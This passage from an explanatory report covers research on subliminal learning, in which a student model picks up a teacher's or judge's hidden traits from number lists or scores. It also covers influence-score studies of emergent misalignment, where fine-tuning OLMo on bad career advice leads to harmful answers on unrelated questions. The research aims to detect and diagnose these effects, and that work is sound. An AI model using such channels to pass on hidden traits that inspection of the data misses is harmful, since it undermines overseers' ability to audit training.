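When the animal was a wolf, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned it rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent with the model's default system prompt. The share reached 97.9 per cent when the system prompt used in both fine-tuning and testing called the model ChatGPT instead.

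The student may not even acquire the teacher's attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat in 42 per cent of answers if their teacher loved cats and 39 per cent if it hated them, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named in 65 per cent of answers if their teacher loved it and 3 per cent if their teacher hated it.

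*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that provides part of the explanation. If the teacher and student share the same starting weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes, whatever its content, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A teacher that differs only in its instructions has the same weights as the student, so the theorem doesn't seem to cover that case directly. Amjith and colleagues cite evidence that such instructions act much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

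If an influence function worked perfectly on the student model that came to prefer wolves, it would rank lists of numbers highest. A reader would probably dismiss those lists as errors. If the data also included a few stories about wolves, the reader would be tempted to blame the stories instead.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested whether a language model could do better. They showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from such datasets and had it repeatedly propose instructions that might have produced them, with a score for each proposal. GPT-5.4-mini didn't name the animal in any of 20 runs. Their method finds a list of numerical vectors that best predicts the whole dataset when used in place of the instructions, then has the model put those vectors into words. It named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, so the data contained information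 about the animal that reading examples hadn't revealed.

Their method also recovered the trait from some datasets that had not passed it on to a student model. Finding a trait in the data therefore doesn't prove that the model learned it.

Subliminal learning is probably not typical of how models learn. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the system prompt changed. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with its usual system prompt did so in only 12.9 per cent without it.

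A related effect can occur in reinforcement learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's hidden trait can reach a student through the judge's scores alone, although the student trains only on its own outputs. Searching those outputs would miss the source of the trait, which is the scores. The effect was not detectable when the judge came from a different model.

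### What influence scores can diagnose

Influence scores can still be evidence against a specific hypothesis, such as that a model recited its answer from one document. If the search included that document and its influence score is accurate and near zero, the model didn't depend on that document alone. Ruling out recitation from many copies requires stronger evidence, ideally from retraining the model without any of them. It also helps to check that the method finds recitation where it does occur, as Grosse and colleagues did with famous passages.

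Researchers also use influence scores to diagnose unwanted behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly much more broadly. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to unrelated test questions were harmful. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, repeating each experiment 12 times.

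| Examples removed | Harmful answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | about 45 |
| Random fifth | about 45 |
| Most influential fifth | about 40 |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55 |

The middle of the ranking was informative too. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each, the models trained on more influential tenths generally gave more harmful answers. This is better evidence for the scores than the deletion experiments in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, perhaps partly because Paulo and colleagues removed 20 per cent of the data instead of 2.5 and averaged over more training runs.

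Redundancy in the data still limited the effect of removing examples. Training on a random 5 per cent of them made the model about as misaligned as training on the full dataset did, so removing the worst fifth was unlikely to eliminate the misalignment. The scores also worked best on the model that had produced them.

This kind of diagnosis requires a measurable behaviour, access to the training data, and retraining to confirm that the selected examples matter more than random ones. It can be done without understanding why they matter. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing data by these ratings changed the model's behaviour less than choosing it by influence. They found no convincing explanation of what made the examples influential.

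The form of the training data may help explain a model's decision. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Vetter and colleagues, who traced internal features associated with misalignment to pretraining documents. An artificial question-and-answer structure, or phrasing typical of a language model, seemed important in turning those features into misbehaviour. A person reading the documents for harmful content could easily overlook such structure or phrasing.

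Chen and colleagues could better explain why their examples mattered because they already knew what induction heads do. Many of the top-ranked examples were repetitive code or markup, and one was the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. Induction heads learn to exploit repetition, so text that most readers would take for an error can help train them. The researchers then generated new repetitive text from patterns in the top examples and added it to the training data, which strengthened the heads by about 10 to 16 per cent in all four models.
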